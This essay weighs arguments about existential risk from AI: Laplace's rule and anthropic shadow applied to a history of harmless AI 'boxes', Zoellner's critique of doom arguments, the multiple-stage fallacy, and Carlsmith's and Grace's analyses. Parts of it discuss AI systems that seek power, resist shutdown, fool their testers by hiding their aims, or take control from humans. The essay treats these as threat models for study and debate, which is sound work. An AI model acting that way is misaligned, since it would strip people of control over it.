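Sceptics often imagine instead that the company has already built many boxes, each larger than the last, and opened them all without harm. Zoellner argued similarly that technology has on average been a civilising force and that growth has brought less war and genocide. Tailcalled replied that the world wars depended on automatic weapons, the Holocaust on trains and the Rwandan genocide on radio, and that a single huge event could outweigh everything else in the average. Zoellner answered that a person's chance of dying by violence had fallen too.

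The record is simpler for human extinction, which has never happened. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from such a record. It assumes that every box has the same chance *f* of being lethal, and that before anyone opens a box, all values of *f* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the general formula, in which an event that has happened M times and failed to happen N times has a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of happening next time. Nobody would have survived a lethal box, so M is zero, and after *n* harmless boxes the chance that the next one is lethal is 1/(*n* + 2).

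If each box has probability *f* of being harmful, a run of *n* harmless boxes has probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Such a run is likely if *f* is low and very unlikely if *f* is high, so each harmless box shifts belief towards low values of *f*. The formula 1/(*n* + 2) is the average of *f* when each value is weighted by (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

After 98 harmless boxes, then, the next has a 1 percent chance of ending the world. If the company keeps opening boxes, the same rule gives a 9 percent chance that at least one of the next ten is lethal, and a 50 percent chance that at least one of the next 99 is.

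Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) reports that the logician John Venn, Keynes and many others ridiculed Laplace's rule. One weakness is that the rule gives a chance of one half before the first box. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that it therefore tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events, and recommends choosing a lower starting point from past cases or common sense. For example, replacing 1/(*n* + 2) with 1/(*n* + 100) gives a starting chance of 1 percent.

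| Harmless boxes so far | Chance that the next is lethal, starting at 50 percent | Chance that the next is lethal, starting at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 8 | 10% | 0.93% |
| 98 | 1% | 0.51% |
| 998 | 0.10% | 0.09% |

Two people whose first estimates differ by a factor of fifty will differ only by a factor of two after 98 boxes. When the record is short, though, the result depends almost entirely on the first estimate, and nobody agrees on how long the record is for AI, which is the reference class problem again. Someone who counts only major generations of chatbots might find six boxes, for which Laplace's rule gives a chance of one in eight, while counting every invention since the stone axe gives a chance close to zero.

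### Why size matters

A more serious objection is that opening a larger box does not repeat the same trial. The philosopher of science John D. Norton notes that Laplace assumed the occurrences to be independent. If the chance of disaster is also fixed, the hundredth box is no more dangerous than the first. But if size is what makes a box lethal, the harmless small boxes are weak evidence about a large one. Similarly, if 98 trucks have crossed a bridge, each heavier than the last, an engineer knows that the bridge can carry the heaviest of them. Whether it can carry the next truck depends on how much heavier that truck is and how the bridge is built.

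If each box is larger than the last, Laplace's result can even reverse. Imagine that the company plans twenty boxes and that there is an even chance that all of them are harmless. Otherwise, the first lethal box is equally likely to be any of the twenty, and every larger box is lethal too. The first box then has a 2.5 percent chance of being lethal. After ten harmless boxes, the chance that the series contains a lethal box has fallen from 50 to 33 percent, but the chance that the next box is lethal has risen to 3.3 percent.

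So the track record helps sceptics more if the next AI system is a small step from the last one than if it can do things that none of the earlier ones could. Tailcalled similarly argued to Zoellner that people should not judge AI by the record of technology in general, because an average that includes speedboats is a poor guide to the few inventions capable of great destruction. Zoellner agreed that extreme risks matter but wanted evidence that those from AI are worse than those from nuclear war or biological weapons.

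### What survivors can learn from surviving

The other objection to the track record is that nobody could have observed a different one, because if an earlier box had killed everyone, no one would be left to examine the record.

Tegmark and Bostrom, a physicist and a philosopher, made this point about disasters in space. Observers can only live in places that have escaped destruction, so they would find no planet-destroying event in their planet's past, however common such events were. The survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years therefore doesn't show that these events are rare. Even if something sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, a few extremely lucky observers could have a history like ours.

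To avoid this problem, Tegmark and Bostrom used the time at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters were frequent, few regions would last long enough for observers to appear on planets that formed late, so almost all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than the Earth. They concluded, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such disasters strike a given place no more than about once in a billion years. They also put the risk from particle accelerators below one in a trillion per year, since the Brookhaven report suggested that nature would trigger the same disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes the factor of a thousand and claims that the report's argument supports a factor of only ten.

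Neither figure measures the risk from AI. Tegmark and Bostrom wrote that their limit does not generally cover disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as nuclear annihilation or extinction by engineered microbes. Only their warning about clean records applies to the boxes.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to calculate how misleading a record of the past can be. The anthropic shadow is the part of possible history that nobody could find in their own past, because it would have prevented them from existing. In their example, a giant volcanic eruption has a one in two chance of happening in a given period, and humans have a one in ten chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 with people on them. Only 50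 of these 550, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past, but the true chance of an eruption is one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

If P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with a disaster in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). When Q is zero, this share is zero whatever P is. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity. If they are right, we can learn nothing about the risk from the 98 harmless boxes, and the figure of 1 percent is meaningless.

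Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards. They thought the bias affects an estimate only if the hazard is uncertain and could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, and the estimate comes largely from records on Earth. Astronomers can avoid much of the problem by looking for asteroids with telescopes. In a second model, Ćirković and colleagues showed that people who have lived through several disasters can infer that such disasters don't usually kill everyone, while people who have seen none have learned nothing about how deadly the first would be.

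Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the anthropic shadow makes essentially no difference. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Jill could have seen an eruption wipe out life on Earth, but she sees that life has survived, and sensibly concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about Earth's history, so Thomas thinks he should draw the same conclusion, even though he would not have been there to see an eruption wipe out life.

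On this view, survivors know their past and need to estimate the chance of an eruption from it. The factor of 5.5 doesn't apply to that problem, because it comes from the reverse calculation, which starts with a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors will probably find in their past. Survivors' long survival is also evidence that potentially fatal eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that, in a long enough record, this evidence cancels the bias.

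If 1,000 worlds have only harmless boxes and another 1,000 have boxes that each carry a 10 percent chance of being lethal, then after twenty boxes have been opened, all of the first group survive but only about 122 of the second. Survivors in both groups have seen the same clean record, but nearly nine in ten of the surviving worlds are safe. Similarly, someone who has survived twenty rounds of Russian roulette with a gun they never checked has good reason to suspect that it was empty.

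Thomas acknowledges that his analysis depends on disputed choices about how to reason when the number of observers depends on chance. His argument still seems stronger than the case against it, which makes observer selection a weaker objection to the track record than the growth of the boxes. But surviving the old boxes is little evidence about a new kind of box, and Thomas himself writes that we do not have much to go on when a catastrophe would be of a novel kind.

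### A box that may bring great benefits

The last box may contain cures for terrible diseases and enough wealth to end poverty, but there is some chance that opening it will end the world. No general principle determines what to do with it. A reasonable person would ask how large that chance is, whether we could get the benefits another way, and whether waiting would make the box safer. A dying patient may sensibly agree to an operation that kills one patient in ten, while a healthy person would refuse it. But neither could accept such a risk on behalf of everyone else, which is in effect what a company would do by opening the box.

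People can agree on the odds of doom and still disagree about this box. Zoellner put the chance of doom from AI at 2 to 20 percent and called that very low. Several commenters accepted the range but thought it alarming. One said it still made AI the most important thing in the world. Another, AnthonyC, thought that given such a chance of extinction within a generation, the whole planet should mobilise as though for total war, if that would help.

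Zoellner also expected people to work out how to control AI if systems stayed near their current level for another decade, and put the chance of doom below 1 percent if AI of roughly human ability arrived after 2040. On those figures, the box would be much safer to open later. A sceptic's own estimates therefore support delay, provided that developers used the time well and the delay itself did not do too much harm.

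## From "more powerful AI will exist" to "AI is dangerous"

Premise 2 of the box argument, that much more powerful AI will exist, is now fairly easy to defend. Many people infer premise 3 directly from it, that such AI could well end the world, as if power and danger were the same thing. Logan Zoellner attacked this power-to-danger inference in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, where he put the chance of doom at 2 to 20 percent.

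### Bad arguments and weak arguments

Zoellner used "bad arguments" to mean long lists of claims, most without evidence and some obviously wrong. His main example was *A List of Lethalities* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been warning about AI for more than two decades. He thought the weak arguments were all versions of one argument: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, will be powerful; powerful systems can do unpredictable things; so AGI could doom us all. He later added a third category for arguments that assume a particular, unlikely course of AI development and then show that it ends badly.

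He ignored the long lists completely. If someone collects a hundred reasons to worry, he wrote, he can collect a hundred reasons for optimism, because people tend to notice whatever supports their own view. So the length of a list shouldn't impress anyone, but the list is still worth reading because one of its items may be right. AnthonyC thought even one plausible route to extinction was too dangerous to overlook. He or she also remarked that most arguments for almost anything are weak, whether or not the conclusion is true, and that one strong argument can outweigh all the weak ones.

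Zoellner did not ignore the weak arguments, but he allowed them only one bit of evidence between them.

### What one bit is worth

One bit of evidence is twice as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of two), so it doubles the odds of the hypothesis. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent gives it odds of 1 to 19. One bit of evidence raises those odds to 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2 in 21, or about 9.5 percent.

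| Starting probability | Starting odds | Odds after one bit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| 13% | 13 to 87 | 26 to 87 | 23% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Zoellner started at 13 percent, the probability that the prediction market Manifold gave for AI wiping out humanity before 2100. He wrote that one bit of evidence would take him to 30 percent, but the right figure is 23 percent. (One bit doubles the odds to 26 to 87, and 26 divided by 87 is 0.30, so he may have mistaken the odds for a probability.) He considered even one bit generous, because it assumes that nobody betting on Manifold had heard the weak arguments before. If they had, the market's probability already reflected those arguments, and he would be counting them twice. He gave the weak arguments one bit in total because restating an argument in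 ten ways does not make it ten times as strong.

One way to check his figure is to ask what people would say if AI were going to turn out well. Some would surely still argue that AI will be powerful and that powerful things are unpredictable, so the argument's existence is almost no evidence of doom. The fact that powerful AI is coming, which the argument relies on, can be stronger evidence, but there is a limit to how strong.

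### Power as a necessary condition

Suppose that AI cannot end the world unless it is very powerful. The probability of catastrophe is then

P(catastrophe) = P(power) × P(catastrophe given power).

If people learn for certain that powerful AI will arrive, P(power) becomes 1 and the probability of catastrophe given powerful AI stays the same. The overall probability of catastrophe therefore rises by a factor of 1/P(power). Someone who thought powerful AI had a 50 percent chance of arriving, and a 10 percent chance of bringing catastrophe if it did, would raise their estimate only from 5 percent to 10 percent. The odds would go from 1:19 to 1:9, a change of slightly more than one bit.

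The news should matter even less to people who expected it. One commenter told Zoellner that he had given too little weight to the fact that developers are building AI and not finding it all that hard. He replied that he already gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving within a decade or two. Certainty would therefore multiply his estimate by only 1.25, from 13 percent to about 16 percent. Similarly, each new record on a test of AI capabilities may remove the last doubts about premise 2, but people who had few doubts left should not become much more afraid.

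If weaker AI could also cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone engineer a virus, the increase is smaller still. More specific news, such as when powerful AI will arrive, can have a larger effect. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI has a 25 percent chance of arriving within five years, and that nearly all the danger comes from it arriving that early, because nobody would be ready. Learning that it will arrive within five years would nearly quadruple their estimate of the danger. But most of that increase comes from their belief about readiness, which needs separate evidence.

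*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses an argument with the same structure. The argument's premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. A person can be certain of the first premise and still think the second very unlikely.

### The same words about electricity

Another way to test the inference is to substitute a different technology, as with the lawnmower in the story of the box. In 1880 someone could have said that electricity would be powerful, that powerful things are unpredictable, and that electricity could therefore doom us all. Both premises would have been true. The same argument applies equally well to steam engines and the internet, and humanity has survived all three.

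This test for over-generalisation shows only that anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous than electricity needs a further reason. It doesn't show that AI is safe. A useless argument can still have a true conclusion, and nobody in 1880 could have proved that electricity would be harmless.

Some people who take the risk seriously have played down the difference between AI and other technologies. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) concluded that "the risk of AI is essentially like the risk of any powerful technology". He wanted to show that concern about AI was respectable, since people already put handles on hammers, limit the production of weapons-grade nuclear material and follow safety guidelines in genetic engineering. This is a sensible case for ordinary precautions, but it undermines premise 3, because most powerful technologies have never come close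 to ending the world.

One commenter offered Zoellner an improved version of the weak argument. Powerful agents do whatever they want, the commenter wrote, and people will try to make AGI share their goals. Nobody has done this before, there may be few second chances, and people have botched big projects in surprisingly stupid ways. Even if they succeed, the commenter added, whoever controls the AGI may be selfish or cruel. Zoellner answered that this was the same argument with more words. That seems unfair, because the new version, unlike the original, doesn't apply to electricity, which doesn't want anything. But the new version depends on claims about AI systems' goals and people's ability to control them, and the systems' power is not evidence for those claims.

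The "human fragility argument" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) instead adds the premise that people could not survive in most of the states the Earth might be in, because we need air, water and temperatures within a narrow range. An AI system powerful enough to transform the planet, deployed without any effort to make it safe, would therefore probably produce a state that kills us.

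The conclusion does not follow from the number of deadly states alone. Most arrangements of a pile of bricks are not houses, but builders regularly produce houses because they do not choose arrangements at random. *ARCHES* acknowledges that whether the conclusion holds depends on which systems people are likely to build, which depends on how much effort they put into safety. The argument is a good reply to someone who thinks no such effort is needed, but it is much less useful for estimating the danger when developers are trying to avoid it.

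### The Englishman of 1780

Even if AI is certain to change the world, it may be too early to do anything useful about it. Ben Garfinkel made this point in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk in London to effective altruists, who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many of them had been drawn to AI by what he called the "big deal" argument. It says that the long-term future matters most, that technology will make it very different from the present, and that AI will probably cause some of the largest changes, so working on AI is a good way to improve the future.

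Garfinkel found the premises plausible but denied that they led to the conclusion. Electricity, steel and the wheel changed the world enormously, but it is hard to think of anything their early developers could have done that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to turn out well for people today would hardly have known what to do. He lacked what Garfinkel called leverage. People have leverage only when more than one outcome is possible, the outcome will last, and they can tell in advance which one is better.

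He considered three ways AI might provide leverage. First, AI might make war between great powers more likely, but even a fairly large war might make little difference to the distant future. Second, early decisions about AI might become permanent, but he could think of few human choices, apart from the major religions, that had lasted so long, and it is hard to know what one would want to make permanent. Third, an accident with a very capable system might derail civilisation. The published case for this relied mostly on thought experiments and on vague concepts such as "optimization power", and many AI researchers who heard a summary were not persuaded.

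One reader of the transcript replied that the Industrial Revolution, unlike AI, never carried a serious chance of killing everyone. This is a good answer for people who already accept premise 3, but it can't support that premise because it assumes that AI is dangerous. Another reader argued, without assuming any danger, that a triangular wheel would never have worked well, but there may be many ways to build a powerful AI system, so early choices could affect which kind the world ends up with.

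Garfinkel still thought work on AI safety more promising than most alternatives, partly because he believed that fewer than a hundred people were doing it with the very long term in mind. But he hesitated to recommend any substantial government policy. He spoke four years before ChatGPT's release, and his suggestion that humans might take a thousand years to hand over control looks less relevant now that AI has advanced so quickly. His main point does not depend on the date, though. Justifying a law requires knowing what the law should do, as well as knowing that AI will matter a great deal.

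He also warned of "justification drift", in which people stay just as worried about AI while their reasons keep changing. He admitted that he had done this himself, first worrying mostly about accidents and then more about instability. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that critics have no standard argument to answer. They have an interest in the matter, because their own critics say their work will destroy the world. People can also have good reasons to change their minds about where a danger lies. But a new reason needs new evidence, and having been confident in the old reason is no basis for confidence in the new one.

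### In defence of weak arguments

The obvious reply to Zoellner is that a weak argument can be enough when the stakes are high. If the chance of human extinction rises from 5 to 9.5 percent, the expected number of deaths rises by about 360 million, even without counting future generations. But that increase depends mostly on the starting estimate of 5 percent. The same argument would move someone who starts at one in a million only to two in a million. If even that is enough to justify drastic action, then so is any story with a bad enough ending. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

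The starting probability therefore matters more than the bit. Zoellner asked readers not to argue about it, but several did. They pointed out that nobody can collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, so the only way to profit on Manifold is to bet against it. He replied that people there bet play money, so they were probably answering in good faith, and that expert surveys gave similar results. A reader responded that without real money the market is just an oddly weighted poll. Others objected to his calling these results a consensus, because the individual estimates behind the average differ very widely.

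One commenter accepted only the weak argument and still put the chance of doom between 10 and 90 percent. Seth Herd, who had put it at about 50 percent, agreed with Zoellner that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but thought the arguments for survival were just as flawed. Zoellner makes a good case that the weak argument shouldn't change anyone's estimate much, but his only reason for starting at 13 percent is that it is what other people think.

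A short argument also gives critics less to refute. In *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, Lovre complains that most arguments for AI extinction risk assume far too much, often without admitting it. Lovre's own argument has two premises. The first is that AI is likely to change every aspect of life very rapidly, and by more than everything that has happened since our species began. The second is that rapid change is hard to steer, especially when it involves a new technology and powerful parties with different interests. The change could therefore go extremely badly for people.

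Lovre's argument doesn't mention any particular disaster, so a critic can't answer it by showing that one is unlikely. This generality weakens the conclusion, which is only that a bad outcome is possible, and Lovre considers talk of exact probabilities a distraction. The assumptions are also bolder than they look, because they include the forecast that AI will bring more change than all of human history. However, Lovre's recommendations are modest. They are understanding the technology as deeply as possible, keeping the peace and the rule of law, and having governments that can respond to surprises, and it would be odd to demand a high probability of doom before agreeing to those.

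### Ten steps at 75 percent

Longer arguments try to supply what the weak argument lacks. In one, the user tailcalled told Zoellner that states and companies now consist of people, so they have to keep people fed and informed to thrive. On this argument, AI will weaken that need, and competition in war, crime and business will reward whoever lets AI search hardest for ways to win. People will lose out unless the winners deliberately protect them.

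Zoellner disputed almost every step, then dismissed the whole argument with a calculation. If there are ten steps and each is 75 percent likely, the chance that all ten are true is 0.75^10, or 5.6 percent. He wanted an argument of at most two sentences, with every claim either self-evident or backed by evidence.

RobertM objected that an argument can be long because the listener is new to the subject, and that many of its details are explanations that need not be true for the conclusion to hold. Another commenter answered that leaving a premise unstated does not make it more likely to be true. Both are right. The number of claims that must be true matters, and an argument's length is not a reliable measure of it.

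Yudkowsky had criticised this sort of calculation years earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50 percent chance of getting through each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chances at 74 percent.

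Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes. People forget to estimate the probability of each stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones succeeded. For example, a candidate who has already won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought. People also treat a stage as essential when there is a way around it. And they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

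The first mistake can greatly change the result. Suppose that tailcalled's ten steps all depend on whether one general picture of AI is right, and that the picture is as likely to be right as wrong. Each step has a 95 percent chance of being true if the picture is right and a 55 percent chance if it is wrong. Each step then has an overall probability of 75 percent, as Zoellner supposed, but the chance that all ten are true is about 30 percent, more than five times his figure.

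Multiplying probabilities is still valid. A commenter on *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* noted that the probability of several things all being true is the product of their probabilities, as long as each probability assumes the earlier things are true. Readers of Yudkowsky's post also disliked the word "fallacy", because it lets people reject an estimate without finding a flaw in it. One quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters constantly broke questions into stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more cautious account of the idea, allows that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. His error was to think that Trump would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage after passing the first four.

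Failing to multiply probabilities is also a mistake. A burglar with a 90 percent chance of picking each lock has only a 35 percent chance of picking ten in a row, which is lower than most people would guess. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain this error. In real life, getting past one obstacle is often a sign that the next will be easier, so people may be assuming the same about the locks, where it doesn't hold.

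People who expect doom can commit the multiple-stage fallacy too. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* is a dialogue in which a character called Doomimir argues that two dozen things will change once AI becomes stronger than people, and that developers can't get them all right on the first attempt. Simplicia, the other character, replies that this argument commits the same fallacy. If each step has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all 24 succeed is only 29 percent. A 90 percent chance overall would require 99.6 percent for each step, which sounds absurdly confident. Yet image generators managed to learn about hands, birds, colours and composition, because these were not separate problems.

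### Several routes to the same end

Yudkowsky's point about ways around a stage matters more for AI than it did for Trump, because a catastrophe could happen in more than one way. If there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5.6 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring is 1 − (1 − 0.056)⁵, or about 25 percent. The overall danger is then serious even though the argument for each route is weak.

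One commenter took this much further, telling Zoellner that there are dozens of independent ways in which AI could cause a mass extinction. If each has around a 10 percent chance, the commenter argued, at least one will happen with more than 99 percent probability. (This takes 44 of them.) Zoellner replied that he could as easily list a thousand ways in which AI might prevent an extinction. The commenter answered that there are a thousand ways to die and a thousand cures, but everyone dies in the end. This is a fair reply to Zoellner's list, because a cure for one disease doesn't protect against another. The weakness of the commenter's argument is its assumption that the risks are independent.

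Most routes to catastrophe share the same conditions, so many of them would close at once if progress stalled or developers learned to control powerful systems reliably. If five routes each have a 5.6 percent chance and all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 5.6 percent. If no two can happen together, it is 28 percent. When claims tend to be true or false together, a long chain of steps is more likely to hold than it looks, and a long list of routes is less dangerous. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes listing routes as the mirror image of Yudkowsky's fallacy.

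The number of routes also depends on how people divide them up. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five. In one, nobody intends to kill, and in the others, the killing is intended by states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. They observe that humanity must avoid all five to survive, which is true by definition and would still be true if they had divided the same events into fifty. They wrote their stories to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, which doesn't require showing how likely any of the stories is.

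Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the method by listing ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Failing that, the goals of powerful systems might lead them to spare us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. To estimate the chance of doom, they multiply the probabilities that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50 percent chance of saving us, the chance of doom is about 6 percent; if each has only a 20 percent chance, it is 41 percent. They think this approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive, not just criticise stories about its end. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, adds that for someone with no opinion either way, the relationships between these layers of protection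 make doom more likely than it first appears.

Leonard Dung argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that people who estimate the risk by listing ways humanity could survive tend to overlook some, and so overestimate the danger. He thinks Cappelen and colleagues, for example, neglected a world with many superhuman systems, none of which can defeat the rest. Listing possible disasters leads to underestimates for the same reason. Dung therefore treats the survival-based estimate as an upper limit and the disaster-based estimate as a lower limit, and recommends calculating both. If the lower limit is higher than the upper limit, at least one of them is wrong.

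This is better than relying on either list alone, but the upper limit is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Someone who believes that each of the four ways to survive is 95 percent likely to fail, but writes down 75 percent because it sounds more reasonable, will get an upper limit of 32 percent instead of 81 percent.

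## The premises that would make the inference stronger

Several writers have tried to state explicitly what has to be added to "AI will be powerful" to reach "AI is dangerous".

### Carlsmith's six claims

Joe Carlsmith, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that, unlike most other dangerous technologies, an AI system with goals of its own might resist the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an AI system could have a reason to seek power even if its developers never wanted it to.

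Carlsmith's argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans that take realistic account of what power over people would allow them to do. He listed six claims that together lead to catastrophe by 2070, and estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
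|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: developers will be able to build such systems at a reasonable price | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: they will have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power against people's intentions than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Damage: some systems in use will seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
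| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity will permanently lose power to them | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's six figures multiply to about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He called such numbers highly unstable. He also pointed out that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe in ways that don't fit all six claims. But he suspected that forecasts this specific are usually wrong, and that he had spent too much time talking to people already worried.

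The other column comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, whose answers Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their figures for the separate claims multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of the probability they gave when asked about all six together. This is partly because each figure is a group median, and the product of the medians need not equal the median for all six claims together, but the gap is also what we would expect from Yudkowsky's warning about multiple stages.

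The superforecasters thought the first three claims were more likely than Carlsmith did, and their figures imply a 42 percent chance that feasibility, incentives and difficulty all hold, compared with 21 percent for his. But if all three hold, his figures imply a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and theirs imply 0.5 percent. The superforecasters were no more confident than Carlsmith that developers would build trustworthy systems, but they were far more confident that people would contain the untrustworthy ones, or that losing power to them would not be a catastrophe.

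Carlsmith had reasons to doubt each of these points. He thought developers might find it hard to control a system's goals, because they select systems for behaviour they can measure. But training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and a system could fool its testers only if it cared about being released and successfully hid its aims. He also expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings. Companies have a strong reason to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake, although the least careful of them may pressure the rest.

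An AI system that seeks power may still fail to get it. It might need money, factories, human helpers and a lot of computing power, while people would be using other AI systems to defend themselves. Carlsmith thought accidents with AI might provoke a reaction like the one that slowed nuclear power. That reaction could fail to prevent further harm if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from the accidents, or if safe systems performed so much worse than risky ones that cautious developers fell behind.

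He replied that the superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much, and that he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also regarded the catastrophe claim as largely a matter of ethics, since it depends on how bad a world run by AI systems would be. The 2070 deadline also explains some of the low figures. The superforecasters put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6 percent, assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

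Premise 2 of the box argument already includes something close to Carlsmith's claims about feasibility and incentives. Someone who now considers both claims certain would get a probability of about 10 percent by multiplying Carlsmith's original figures for the other four, so most of the dispute remains.

### Where Grace sees gaps

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, reduced the case for existential risk from AI to three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Second, achieving those goals would probably leave a future worth no more to us than an empty universe. Third, such systems could take control of the future from humans.

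She objects to the first step because "pursuing goals" can mean very different things. A thermostat pursues a goal in a weak sense, but it doesn't acquire resources to heat the house better. A system that seized every opportunity to advance its goal would be alarming, whatever the goal was. But a system might run a shop's finances very well by behaving as a good manager does, without searching for strange new ways to make money. If relentless systems tend to cause trouble, customers have a reason to buy milder ones, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules.

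Grace also doubts that a system's goals must match ours exactly. People disagree about values, and most of us don't consider a future shaped by other people's values a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, might produce a future that repeats a single perfect moment forever. Grace answered that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet image generators trained on many photographs rarely leave out the nose. This is a good reply if AI systems learn values as they learn faces, but, as she acknowledged, it fails if a system works out what its trainers want to see and only pretends to have the right goals.

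As for taking control, Grace thinks people credit intelligence with achievements that belong to societies. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined it. So nobody should expect a system slightly cleverer than one person to invent better weapons than a whole country can. Conquest is also a poor way to achieve most goals. Grace wrote that ruling the universe might help her find good romance, but would take an absurd amount of effort.

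These objections are strongest against the idea that a single system would suddenly take over. They are weaker against the idea of millions of copies working together, and Grace herself expected AI systems to be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing human knowledge.

Her last objection is a test like the one with electricity, but it uses a much closer comparison, corporations. They pursue goals, but nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and a company that pursues only revenue may do serious harm. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. The three steps therefore seem to show that corporations will destroy everything we value, but hardly anyone believes this.

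One reader of a later AI Impacts post accepted the conclusion, at least for unchecked corporations, and mentioned leaded petrol and the Bhopal gas leak. Another asked whether the methods that restrain companies would also restrain AI. The first reader replied that multinationals already hire teams of accountants to find gaps in tax law, and that an organisation with advanced AI could search for loopholes on a much larger scale.

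A more natural answer to Grace is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the police, and who need food and air. She anticipated this and said that the argument should then mention it, which seems right. The case for existential risk also needs the claim that AI systems will be able to do without people, which no system can do today, though some future ones may. Grace concluded that the risk was a reasonable concern but did not see how anyone could find catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

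### Ten possible additions

Assuming rival systems with bad goals is only one way to argue from power to danger. AI Impacts later published a list of ten arguments, each of which adds a different premise.

| Argument | What it adds to "AI will be powerful" |
|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare |
| Second species | Abilities superior to ours will make AI dominant, as ours made us dominant over other animals |
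| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to systems that decide better than they do |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices |
| Human non-alignment | AI will enable some people to create a future that others would find catastrophic |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will hasten and spread other dangerous technologies |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody will understand how the systems work |
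| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that harms everyone |
| Large impacts | Large effects generally bring a higher chance of large risks |
| Expert opinion | Well-placed groups often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 0.4 to 5 percent |

Refuting Carlsmith's argument therefore doesn't refute the others. The argument from human non-alignment, for example, would still work if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, though its weakness is that it applies to anything that gives people more power. But the ten arguments are not independent, and AI Impacts warns that several of them describe the same scenario in different terms or rely on the same evidence.

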